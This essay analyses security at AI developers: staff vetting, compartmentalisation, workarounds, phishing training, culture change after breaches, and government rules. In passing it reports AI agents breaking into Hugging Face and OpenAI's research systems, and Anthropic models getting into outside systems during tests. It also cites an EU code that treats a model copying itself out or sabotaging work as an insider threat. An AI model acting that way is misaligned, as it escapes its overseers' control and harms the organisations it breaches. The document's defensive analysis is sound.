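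In June 2026 the government briefly applied such controls to entire models. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This included the company's own foreign staff (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

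### Vetting by level of access

Just Security published its proposal in July, partly in response to that episode. The proposal calls for developers to adopt technology control plans, which defence and semiconductor firms have used for decades to set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The more harm an employee could do with her access, the more closely the developer would vet her. Most staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared against government lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, would also be asked about their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something close to a security clearance, including a detailed questionnaire, a review of their finances and foreign ties, and continuous vetting.

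The base-rate calculation supports this approach because checking fewer people produces fewer false alarms. RAND's SL3 allows no more than 20 people to copy the weights, so a check that wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent people would wrongly flag about one of them. A company can investigate one person carefully and fairly, but could never do so for 250. The check is no more accurate when fewer people take it, and at the same base rate, a person it flags is still 98 per cent likely to be innocent. But the base rate may be higher in such a group, since a spy would try to join it.

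The questions about foreign contacts need more care than the proposal gives them. Just Security takes them from a rule for military exports, under which nationality alone doesn't bar someone from access. The rule looks at regular travel to certain countries, business or financial ties there, and continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. An engineer who phones her mother in Shanghai every Sunday has continuing contact with a Chinese national. A developer that counted every such call would flag nearly everyone with family in China, which is close to screening by nationality. It would do better to ask the engineer whether anyone has used her family ties to ask her for something, and to make it safe for her to answer.

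A California law makes thorough vetting harder. An employer that buys an investigative report on a worker from an outside firm must tell her what the inquiry covers, get her written permission and let her request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the developer only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override California's procedures for a small set of sensitive AI jobs.

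Lyons is right that a real spy would learn a lot from her own file. But nearly everyone the check flags is innocent, and a person who can't see her file can't point out that it confuses her with somebody else, or that the company she supposedly owns in Shenzhen closed in 2015. If Congress removes the right to a copy, it should replace it with another way to correct mistakes. For example, an independent reviewer with a clearance could read the file, question the employee about the facts in it and overrule the recommendation if her answers prove true.

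## Need to know and its costs

Vetting misses some spies, and it doesn't stop a hacker who logs in with an honest engineer's password. An AI developer can limit what either could take by applying need to know, the rule that people see only what their own task requires. Under this rule, even an engineer who has passed every check can't read about a project she doesn't work on. Security staff also call this compartmentalisation, because it divides the company's knowledge into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed access.

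### How access adds up

If each person who can read a secret has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it this year, independently of everyone else, then with 50 people the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5 per cent. With 1,000 people it is about 63 per cent, even though each person is just as trustworthy.

Compartments also limit how much a leak reveals. If a company with 1,000 staff splits its work into 20 projects of 50 people, there is still a 63 per cent chance that somebody leaks, but each leaker can expose only one of the 20 projects.

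It is fair to assume independence for careless mistakes, such as leaving a laptop on a train, because one engineer's forgetfulness has little to do with another's. The assumption fails when a single event exposes everybody. If the only danger is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone breaks into the messaging system they all use, the chance of a leak is 0.1 per cent whether 50 people use it or 1,000. The assumption also fails when an attacker picks targets. If a foreign service can find out who has access and approaches ten of them, with a 2 per cent chance of recruiting each, it has an 18 per cent chance of recruiting at least one in a group of either size. Cutting the list from 1,000 names to 50 would then achieve little, and might even help the service work out whom to approach.

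### Groves's compartments and Oppenheimer's colloquium

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, applied need to know to tens of thousands of people. General Leslie Groves, who directed it, made the rule much stricter than the civilian scientists before him had. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, explains that employees were allowed only the classified information they needed for their jobs. They worked in small teams that weren't allowed to discuss one another's work. The army divided up factory blueprints so that no single part revealed much, and required suppliers to make equipment in one place and assemble it in another. Plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers to disguise what the materials were for.

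Groves had good reasons for compartmentalising the work. The army feared that if Germany learned about the bomb, it would speed up its own research or sabotage the American plants. The project was also hiring so many people, from so many places, that its leaders expected some spies to get through, and compartments would limit what each one could learn.

J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, he insisted that weekly colloquia and other exchanges were essential for solving difficult problems. A chemist can't give a physicist a result missing from a calculation if neither knows what the other is working on.

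Los Alamos was much less open with the project's other sites. In June 1943 Groves and Oppenheimer agreed with Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, that the two laboratories would share only information that would benefit the work at both. The agreement named the people who could exchange it and ruled out some subjects, including the project's timetable. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to travel to Chicago. Within weeks Oppenheimer was worried that these channels were inadequate.

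Other scientists objected more strongly. The physicist Edward Condon spent only a month at Los Alamos before deciding he would be more useful at his old company, and complained that the security policy depressed him. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the bomb could have been ready 18 months earlier. Researchers had failed to realise that they could produce enough U-235, the light form of uranium, to make bombs because, as he put it, "the two two's were in a different compartment". Szilard was a fierce critic of the policy and was guessing at what would have happened without it, so his estimate is weak evidence of how long the delay was. His explanation of the cause is more convincing, since scientists can't ask another compartment for a fact they don't know exists.

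Groves valued speed above secrecy. He later wrote that "speed of accomplishment was paramount", and for that reason he cleared Oppenheimer despite suspicions that resurfaced at a hearing in 1954.

### A spy with a right to be there

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and refugee from Germany, came to Los Alamos with the British team. He learned much of the bomb's technical detail there and passed it to the Soviet Union. British authorities didn't arrest him until early 1950. The National Counterintelligence Center says the project's own agents didn't learn of Soviet spying at Los Alamos until after the war.

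Need to know couldn't have kept the bomb's secrets from Fuchs, because he needed them for his work. Stricter compartments might have limited what he learned outside that work, but they would also have limited what every honest scientist in the laboratory learned. The rule works best against people who have no reason to see a secret and least against those who need it most, who are also the people a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit.

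The Soviet Union also had sources at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories, and another at Los Alamos, an army sergeant called David Greenglass. A service with spies in several compartments can combine what they learn, which Groves's rules often prevented the project's own scientists from doing. The compartments still had value, since a spy in a uranium plant presumably learned far less than Fuchs. But a developer that relies on compartments should assume that a determined state will try to get into more than one.

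### Tents, a shared repository and a closed building

OpenAI adopted a version of these rules that it calls "information tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that only staff whom the company has "read in" to a project can see its code and data, and they can discuss it only with each other. OpenAI applied these rules to o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that internal systems stay offline unless someone has explicitly approved a connection to the internet. An intruder in such a system can't simply send its files to an outside computer.

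The tents reportedly made it harder for teams to work together. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, adding that OpenAI later began giving people access to the particular things they needed. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes frustrated teams and information barriers even between senior staff. All three articles summarise the same Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed sources, so they don't confirm one another.

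OpenAI apparently did not restrict access to much of its code by project. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the company had stored most of its code in a single repository. According to five people familiar with the company's practices, anybody who could open the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Some employees had worried about this for years. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither the model weights nor other critical details of its models.

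These accounts are compatible, because a company can keep most of its code in one place and most of its valuable code somewhere else. A shared repository also lets a programmer who changes a common component find every program that depends on it and check that they all still work.

An intruder who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access. The Hacktron researchers reached the shared repository this way in July 2026. The 2023 intruder read messaging channels that OpenAI said were open to all staff. In late October 2026 a start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached channels where staff discuss sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records, which doesn't settle whether Cathedral read anything about the models.

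Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a Menlo Park building that is closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026). This makes it harder to overhear a conversation or read a screen, but it protects the lab's files only if Meta also restricts access to them.

### When software can read everything

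Size used to give large document stores some protection. The people who spoke to Reuters described OpenAI's repository as dense and complicated, which may have deterred some attackers. AI agents weaken that protection. If a company has 200,000 internal documents, a person who skims each one in two minutes would need about 6,700 hours, or more than three working years, to get through them all. A hundred copies of an agent, each taking five seconds per document, would finish in under three hours.

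An agent can also combine documents that reveal little separately. One might give the number of chips in a new cluster, another its opening date, and a third the name of the team that has booked it. From all three, the agent could estimate how large the next model will be and when training will start. Alfozan allegedly used OpenAI's internal AI tool to find out which of the company's officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. The tool could have worked this out from several documents even if none of them contained the answer.

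This increases the harm from each leak in the access calculation, even if every employee's chance of leaking stays at 0.1 per cent. Permissions that someone forgot to remove also become more dangerous. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) notes that AI models make such oversights easier to find and exploit.

Defenders can use the same tools. OpenAI has its models search for excessive permissions and unintended connections between systems, and it says AI helped it identify who planted the bug in its conference room, according to the Los Angeles Times. The search for permissions is probably more useful, since it can find a gap to close before anyone steals anything.

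### What the rule costs

Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a guide for officials who classify American nuclear research, argues that secrecy makes researchers repeat work others have already done. At an AI developer, one team might pay for a large training experiment without knowing that another team had already tried the same idea and found that it didn't work. Failed experiments are especially easy to repeat, because nothing in the finished model shows that anyone ran them.

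Need-to-know restrictions also make debugging slower. Suppose a model starts making mistakes in arithmetic because another team has changed how it prepares the training data. An engineer who can read that team's change history might find the cause in an hour. If the history is restricted, she may spend a week checking her own code first. Then she has to request access without being able to say what she is looking for.

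When fewer people have access to a project, fewer can spot its errors, and the access calculation applies here too. If each reader has a 0.5 per cent chance of noticing a serious mistake, the chance that at least one notices it is 22 per cent with 50 readers and 99 per cent with 1,000. These figures again assume that readers act independently, which is too generous because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Quist reports a related view that compartments weaken review inside an organisation and make researchers more likely to follow dead ends. His evidence is mostly the testimony of scientists and officials, and much of it concerns secrecy towards outsiders, so it is weak evidence of how large this cost would be at a company.

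The rule does the most harm when it excludes people whose job is to judge the work. A safety team testing a new model needs to know whether the training data contained the test questions, because if it did, a good score means very little. The team can't check this if it has no access to the training records. An outside auditor is in a worse position, since she may not know which records exist. A project manager with a release date to meet also has a motive to decide that a sceptical colleague doesn't need to know.

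Quist gives a political example of the same problem. In the 1960 presidential election, the challenger claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in missiles. Secret flights over Soviet territory had produced evidence against this, but the governing party's candidate couldn't reveal it. Voters had to judge the claim without the best evidence, and Quist thinks this may have affected the very close result.

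Secrecy can also make it harder for a laboratory to keep and recruit staff. Condon left Los Alamos, and the American weapons laboratories later had trouble recruiting scientists who wanted to publish. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture partly to attract employees.

A 1946 report on wartime science, which Quist quotes, concluded that "the best security lies in speed, in achievement, rather than in secrecy". The physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner argued that a country relying on speed will struggle to stay ahead if its rival learns everything it knows and reveals nothing in return. Both arguments are mainly about sharing results with outsiders. A developer can publish nothing and still let its researchers talk freely to one another, which is roughly what Oppenheimer wanted.

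### Access by role

Defenders of need to know can reply that most of these drawbacks come from giving people either full access or none, and that a company can set access by role instead. OpenAI already promises in its *security measures*, part of its customer terms, to restrict stored data according to staff members' responsibilities. In research, the engineer with the arithmetic problem could read the other team's change history without seeing its new training method. A safety evaluator could read every training record for the model she is testing, on a system that doesn't let her copy them, and an auditor could have the same access until the audit ends.

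Graded access can preserve most of the benefit of openness at little extra risk. Suppose the developer adds ten expert reviewers to the 50 people on a project, and each expert has a 20 per cent chance of noticing the serious mistake. The chance that somebody notices rises from 22 to 92 per cent, while the chance of a leak rises only from about 5 to 6 per cent. Opening the project to all 1,000 staff would raise the chance that somebody notices to 99 per cent, but would raise the chance of a leak to 63 per cent.

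This resembles what Compton suggested in December 1942, when he proposed letting more responsible people work free of the compartments. Such people would be valuable recruits for a foreign intelligence service, as Fuchs was, so they need the most careful vetting. Someone also has to keep permissions up to date, because people change jobs and rarely ask to lose their old access.

Grading doesn't fully resolve Szilard's objection, because a manager still has to decide who needs a fact before anyone knows where it will be useful. A developer could let all its researchers read a list of each project's unsolved problems, without the methods. If the list leaked, a rival would learn something about the company's plans, but much less than it would learn from the methods.

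Safety staff should have access by default to the records of any model they have to judge, because everyone knows in advance that they will need those records. A project leader who wants to withhold something should have to persuade somebody outside the project.

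## How security practices are adopted or evaded

Access limits protect an AI developer only if its staff follow them even when a deadline is close and a colleague asks to borrow a password. Whether staff do this depends on how well the rules fit their work and what they assume about the danger.

### Practices, values and assumptions

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein described culture in three layers. The first is visible practices, such as badges and locked doors. The second is stated values, which appear in policies and the chief executive's speeches. The third is underlying assumptions, which people act on without discussing them, such as the assumption that anyone who has reached the research floor must work there.

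The International Atomic Energy Agency drew on Schein's work in its 2008 guide to nuclear security culture. In its model, the deepest layer of culture is the belief among staff that a credible threat exists and that security is important. The agency treats this belief as the basis for management systems and for the behaviour of leaders and staff. Excellent cameras do little to protect a power station if its guards stop watching the screens because they are sure that nobody would steal uranium.

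Staff can comply with a security rule without believing that it matters. Suppose a developer tells its staff to stop anyone who isn't wearing a badge. Auditors announce a visit for the first week of March, and that week staff stop 19 of the 20 people the auditors send in without badges. In June the security team sends in another 20 without telling anybody, and staff stop four. Most of the staff who held the door open in June probably thought it would be rude not to. The company can get staff to follow the rule when it expects an audit, but the June figure is a better guide to its culture.

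### A budget for compliance

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Compliance depended largely on the personal burden employees experienced or expected, and on what they got in return. They complied up to a certain point, after which their compliance declined. Beautement and colleagues therefore advise companies to treat willingness to comply as a limited budget and use it where it matters most.

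For example, an engineer might put up with 20 minutes of security tasks a day, and she already spends 12 logging in and 8 requesting access to files. The company then tells her to encrypt every file she sends to a colleague, which takes another 5 minutes. She now has to drop something, and she will choose what. She may well borrow a colleague's login instead of requesting access, because that saves the most time, although it could do far more harm than sending an unencrypted file. The security team could have avoided this by first cutting 5 minutes elsewhere.

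Seventeen interviews can show how some people reason about rules, but not how common that reasoning is. The limit is also probably less fixed than the word "budget" suggests, since people will presumably put up with more for a rule that makes sense to them.

### Shadow security

*Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews at one large multinational company. The participants had junior or lower-management jobs in the United States or Britain. They volunteered through a staff newsletter, talked for about 50 minutes and received the equivalent of $40. The interviewers asked about their experience of security policies and didn't press them to admit to breaking any.

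All 118 people knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it, but many still broke the rules. Forty-seven said that following procedure slowed down their work, and 37 wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used. Thirteen described people using colleagues' accounts because setting up access took so long. One new team member got his own access about four months after he arrived, when he was about to leave. Another 43 had found ways round security measures that blocked their work, such as asking an outside contact to rename a file so that the company's filter would let it through.

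These employees cared about security and invented their own version of it, which Kirlappos and colleagues call shadow security. One copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted them from it, clearly trying to be careful, but someone who finds the stick can often recover deleted files. When employees borrow accounts, the log shows the wrong person's name. Widespread rule-breaking also makes a thief harder to notice, because many honest people are behaving unusually too.

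People who volunteer to talk about security may care about it more than their colleagues, so 108 out of 118 is probably too high. The counts of workarounds are more likely to be too low, because participants raised them without being asked and some must have kept quiet. Both figures come from a single company, so they are weak evidence of how common shadow security is elsewhere.

### What phishing training achieves

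Kirlappos and colleagues give three reasons why people break security rules. People may not know about the rule or the risk, may find the rule too burdensome, or may find it impossible to follow. Training addresses only the first of these, but organisations commonly use it in response to all three.

The best evidence on training concerns phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. The employer randomly assigned them to five groups and sent each person one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive, and either general or about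 that email. In the fifth, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

In Ho and colleagues' study of phishing training at a health system, about 12 per cent of the trained groups clicked, averaged over the ten emails used, compared with about 14 per cent of the untrained group, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email made a much bigger difference. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, while 31 per cent fell for one about the vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56 per cent of all staff had clicked at least once. The health system also required a separate security course every year, but the study found no significant link between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked.

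The small effect doesn't show that people can't learn to recognise phishing, because only those who clicked on a phishing email saw any training, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed the interactive version were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but they may already have been more careful. The trial measures the effect of a company buying such a programme for busy staff.

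HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) gives the case for continuing phishing training. The health system receives about 30 million emails a month, and even a filter that worked 99.9 per cent of the time could let through about 15,000 malicious ones, which staff would have to recognise. If staff clicked on these as often as on the simulated ones used in training, the training would cut clicks from about 2,100 a month to about 1,800. That would save the security team some work, but a single click may be enough to let an intruder in.

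### Making the safe route the easy one

A developer can do more with protections that don't rely on staff vigilance than with those that do. A physical security key, which RAND's SL2 already includes, stops an attacker from logging in with only a password stolen through a fake login page. The key won't stop a malicious download, but it works equally well when the engineer is tired. OpenAI has automated some of its checks for the same reason. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's AI tools look for weaknesses in code changes and sort almost all security alerts before a person sees them, while people still make the high-impact decisions.

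Where staff do have to act, the safe way of doing something should also be the fastest. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) recommends making security the default, so that acting insecurely takes more time or effort. At the company that Kirlappos and colleagues studied, staff in a new wing with shared desks cleared them every evening because somebody else might sit there the next day. Similarly, posters about password sharing won't do much to stop staff borrowing logins if official access takes a week and getting a colleague's password takes a minute. An AI developer could approve routine access requests automatically within minutes and have people review only the sensitive ones. Fast approval matters more in a company that divides its work into compartments, because every new compartment produces more requests.

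Staff also need a reason to report problems, including their own mistakes. In the shadow security study, eight participants said that the company seemed to ignore what they reported. One had pointed out that a contractor's laptop still held a director's information. An employee who gets no answer will probably not report anything again. Fear of punishment is worse, because it delays the most urgent reports. An engineer might realise that she has typed her password into a fake page, and that an intruder is already copying a one-terabyte weights file over a one-gigabit connection. If she waits until morning, the intruder will have the whole file, but if she calls security within ten minutes, they may stop the copy at 7.5 per cent, which is less than the tenth that RAND assumes a thief could use.

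Kirlappos and Sasse argue that most employees are trustworthy, and that treating them as untrustworthy makes rules more expensive to enforce and encourages people to evade them. Anthropic has said it will teach staff about insider risk and set up a programme to encourage them to report risks internally, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. The training could discourage reporting if it leaves staff thinking that the company suspects them.

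### Openness, rapid hiring and competition

Frontier developers have inherited some assumptions that make security practices harder to adopt. Machine learning developed in universities, where researchers talk freely about unfinished work, and developers have kept some of that openness because it helps people come up with ideas. A researcher with that background may not think of a chat with a friend at a rival company as a security decision.

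Staff usually pick up security habits from managers and colleagues, and rapid hiring weakens this. In the shadow security study, 57 participants said they absorbed security messages through discussion with their manager or colleagues, and the three managers who took part had received no security training. If a company doubles in size every year, half its staff have been there for less than a year, so a new team may have nobody to learn from. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risks, asked in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint whether AI companies' ability to manage those risks is growing as fast as their workforces.

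Competition makes time spent on security seem like a greater loss. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Competition should also encourage companies to strengthen security, since a company that is ahead has more to lose from theft. But engineers notice a missed release date immediately, while a theft may never be discovered.

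### The staff warnings at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees began raising concerns about security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff took these concerns to senior leaders and the board. The staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he shared with some board members after an outsider broke into the company's messaging system.

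The complaints concerned the shared code repository and research documents kept on Slack and GitHub. Three people also said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, such as the sandboxes (closed environments) where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and nobody consistently checked whether the changes had made them less secure.

OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said that its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job", that it had restricted access to sensitive work, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. At least as Reuters reports it, OpenAI didn't dispute that staff gave the warnings, and the word "now" is consistent with the claim that it once lacked regular reviews. But the critics are unnamed, and people who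 feel ignored by their managers may underestimate what the managers did.

The warning about sandboxes now looks accurate. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman writes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, using leaked passwords and security flaws, some of them previously unknown. As OpenAI's president, he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the breach. Regular reviews might have found some of these weaknesses, though perhaps not the unknown flaws. People tend to remember the warnings that came true, so one accurate prediction is weak evidence that the staff's judgement was good overall.

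### Spies at the playground

OpenAI's training covers situations outside the office. In one scenario that the Wall Street Journal describes, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about the employee's work while making small talk. Other sessions cover people who offer money, eavesdrop in cafes or try to seduce staff. Trainers tell a story about a foreign intelligence service that sent a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat in Russia, then a redheaded woman, then a young man. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

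Staff are also trained not to wear OpenAI's logo outside the office, to put privacy screens on their laptops on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has recruited a cleaner. They later get reminders on Slack.

The phishing trial is only a rough guide to whether this works, because meeting a stranger at a playground is different from receiving an email, and a story about champagne is easier to remember than a web page that people close within ten seconds. The reminders may be more useful than the stories. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who received training did no better than people who received only emails warning them about the consequences of failing. Some of the rules could also work even if employees forget their training, such as using laptops with built-in privacy screens and escorting cleaners in research rooms so that they can't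 study the whiteboards unobserved.

At a San Francisco playground, nearly every parent who asks an AI developer's employee about her work is just making conversation. She can't tell which parents have another motive, and she shouldn't have to. It would be more practical for her employer to give her a dull answer she can use with everyone, and someone to tell if the same person keeps asking.

### Engineers moved to security in 2026

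In August 2026, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its product engineers to security for what it called a sprint. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* calls them product engineers, while Reuters calls them production engineers. The engineers used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to investigate suspected flaws, reproduce them in isolated environments and prepare fixes for review. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* says a recent sprint, presumably this one, involved more than 250 people and had "the urgency of an incident response".

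Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. A month earlier, it had disclosed three incidents in which its models got into outside systems during tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company blamed the incidents on "a failure of operational security" as well as faults in the models' behaviour. Anthropic began blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of human and automated accounts that can access model weights, neither of which relies on staff being careful.

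On 2 November, OpenAI said it was planning another security sprint, this time with Cathedral Systems, the start-up that had claimed days earlier to have broken into Anthropic. It also more than quadrupled its rewards to outsiders who find critical flaws. OpenAI published the announcement after Reuters asked about the staff warnings and a day before the Reuters story appeared, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Reuters's questions may have affected the timing, but the partnership probably took too long to arrange to have been a response to them.

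### Analysis or incidents

Staff at OpenAI had been giving warnings for more than three years, and the largest known reassignment came within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. The company made some changes in between, such as hiring a new security chief in October 2024 and restricting access to projects in 2025. The reason for the restrictions is unclear, but Futurism suggests that the government may have been imposing stricter standards, and notes that OpenAI had signed a $200 million defence contract about a month earlier.

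Analysis also had some influence in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company's work on safeguards became more urgent because of the incident and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. AI tools for finding flaws had also improved, so the same number of people would have achieved less in a 2023 sprint.

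On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would start training its next model in January instead of November, partly to improve the protection of its weights, and would move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. That may well be true, but the decision came four months after Anthropic disclosed the three incidents, and they probably affected how readily staff and investors accepted the delay.

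Incidents seem to determine when developers move large numbers of people to security, while earlier analysis helps those people decide what to work on. The public record probably exaggerates the role of incidents, because a company that acts on a good memo has no reason to announce it. A developer can also learn from another organisation's incident, which is much less damaging than having its own. According to ITPro, Anthropic strengthened its sandboxes partly because of evidence that OpenAI had shared.

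### Signs that a culture has changed

A company can change its rules much faster than its assumptions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its main security document by 18 August. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the incident showed the company its existing safety assumptions weren't strong enough. It also quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, as saying that people can't continue their work until training runs meet the new requirements. Such a rule can work even if researchers resent it, as long as managers enforce it when a launch is late.

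The number of security repairs an organisation makes doesn't show much about its culture. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, which could mean that its staff are diligent or that its systems were in poor condition. Amodei says the scale is typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* charts serious findings that staff marked as complete, but notes that this doesn't mean anyone independently verified the repairs. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* proposes better measures, such as where findings get stuck before they reach somebody who can fix them. If findings wait months for managers with products to ship, those managers probably still put shipping ahead of security.

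Reports from staff are useful evidence if the company knows how many there should have been. A rise in real reports could mean that employees are more alert or that more people are attacking them. But if the security team stages 100 suspicious approaches and staff report 12, then stages another 100 a year later and staff report 45, reporting has probably improved. This comparison only works if the approaches are equally convincing in both years. The phishing emails in the health system's trial varied so much in how easy they were to spot that a company could make its staff look far more careful by sending easier ones.

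What a company gives up for security is also evidence of its priorities. Amodei described six weeks as a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a rival releases a better model in December and Anthropic still waits, that will be stronger evidence, though mainly of what senior management thinks.

Anthropic's reassigned engineers may provide a natural test of whether secondment changes the habits of ordinary staff. ITPro describes the 150 engineers as seconded, so many will presumably return to their old teams. A year later, the company could check whether those teams share logins less often than similar teams that had no one seconded.

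## What governments require, offer and suspect

Anthropic could decide for itself to delay a model and move engineers to security, but developers depend on governments for secret warnings about foreign spies. A government can also set security rules, investigate thefts, buy a developer's models, and compete with the developer for control over how people use them. These roles conflict because a developer will describe its weaknesses more freely to an agency that protects it than to one that might fine it or cancel its contract, and these agencies may all belong to the same government.

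### Protections that aren't for sale

An intelligence agency might intercept a message in which a foreign service discusses paying somebody at a San Francisco AI company. The company's security chief would very much want to read it, but if word got out, the foreign service might work out how the agency obtained the message and change its methods. The agency therefore shares such warnings only with people who hold a clearance, which a developer can't obtain for its staff on its own. Even a cleared security chief might have to restrict access to a project without telling its engineers why.

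Nevo wants intelligence agencies to send developers regular and emergency reports on threats to AI systems. He also wants the government to license or release some of its anti-tamper technology, which protects hardware from people with physical access to it. The government has sometimes refused to share this technology.

Governments can also threaten other governments. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national deterrence strategy as their top priority, because a company can sue a rival but can't impose sanctions on a state. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a firm that tests developers' security, and the agenda discloses that its recommendations could increase demand for the firm's services. This is a reason for caution about its calls for more testing and auditing, but less so about its support for deterrence, because Irregular can't sell that.

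Developers also have too little reason to buy some protections that are for sale. Suppose a theft of weights would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else another $9 billion, and that a $300 million security programme would cut the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. On average, the programme would save the developer $100 million, which is less than it costs, but would save society as a whole $1 billion. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state hiding a backdoor in a model to use in wartime, which wouldn't affect the company's profits in peacetime.

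A government can close this gap by requiring the programme or by paying for part of it. But its officials may be blamed for a theft and lose nothing if a model is delayed, so they could easily demand a programme that costs $2 billion and saves $1 billion.

### Security duties in Europe and the American states

European and American rules mostly make developers describe their security and report serious failures. They leave the choice of protections largely to the developer.

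| Rules | Developers covered | Main security duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Those that sign it; the security chapter concerns models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations | Set a security goal and take measures to meet it; report serious breaches | The European Commission's AI Office; under the AI Act, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
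| California's SB 53 | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework that covers the protection of unreleased weights; report critical incidents | The state's emergency office receives reports; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers, on a similar definition | Publish a similar framework; report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

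The EU code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign still has to show that it meets the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the riskiest models and the buildings and machines that hold them.

The code requires each developer to set a security goal that specifies which attackers the developer means to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the developer expects. A developer could therefore set a goal well short of RAND's SL5, although the goal has to take the model's abilities into account. The insider measures include background checks on staff and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, and training in recognising and reporting insider threats. The code also counts a model as an insider threat if it tries to copy itself out of the company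 or sabotage the company's work.

The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent out information requests that month. A developer can be fined for giving false answers, although a request isn't an accusation. The requests may also create a new security problem. A full description of a company's defences would be very useful to a thief, so the AI Office has to guard the answers about as well as the developer does.

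California's law counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured as a result, so a spy who copies the weights and uses them quietly for a year may never trigger a report. The EU code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. This is much closer to what a government would need to warn other developers.

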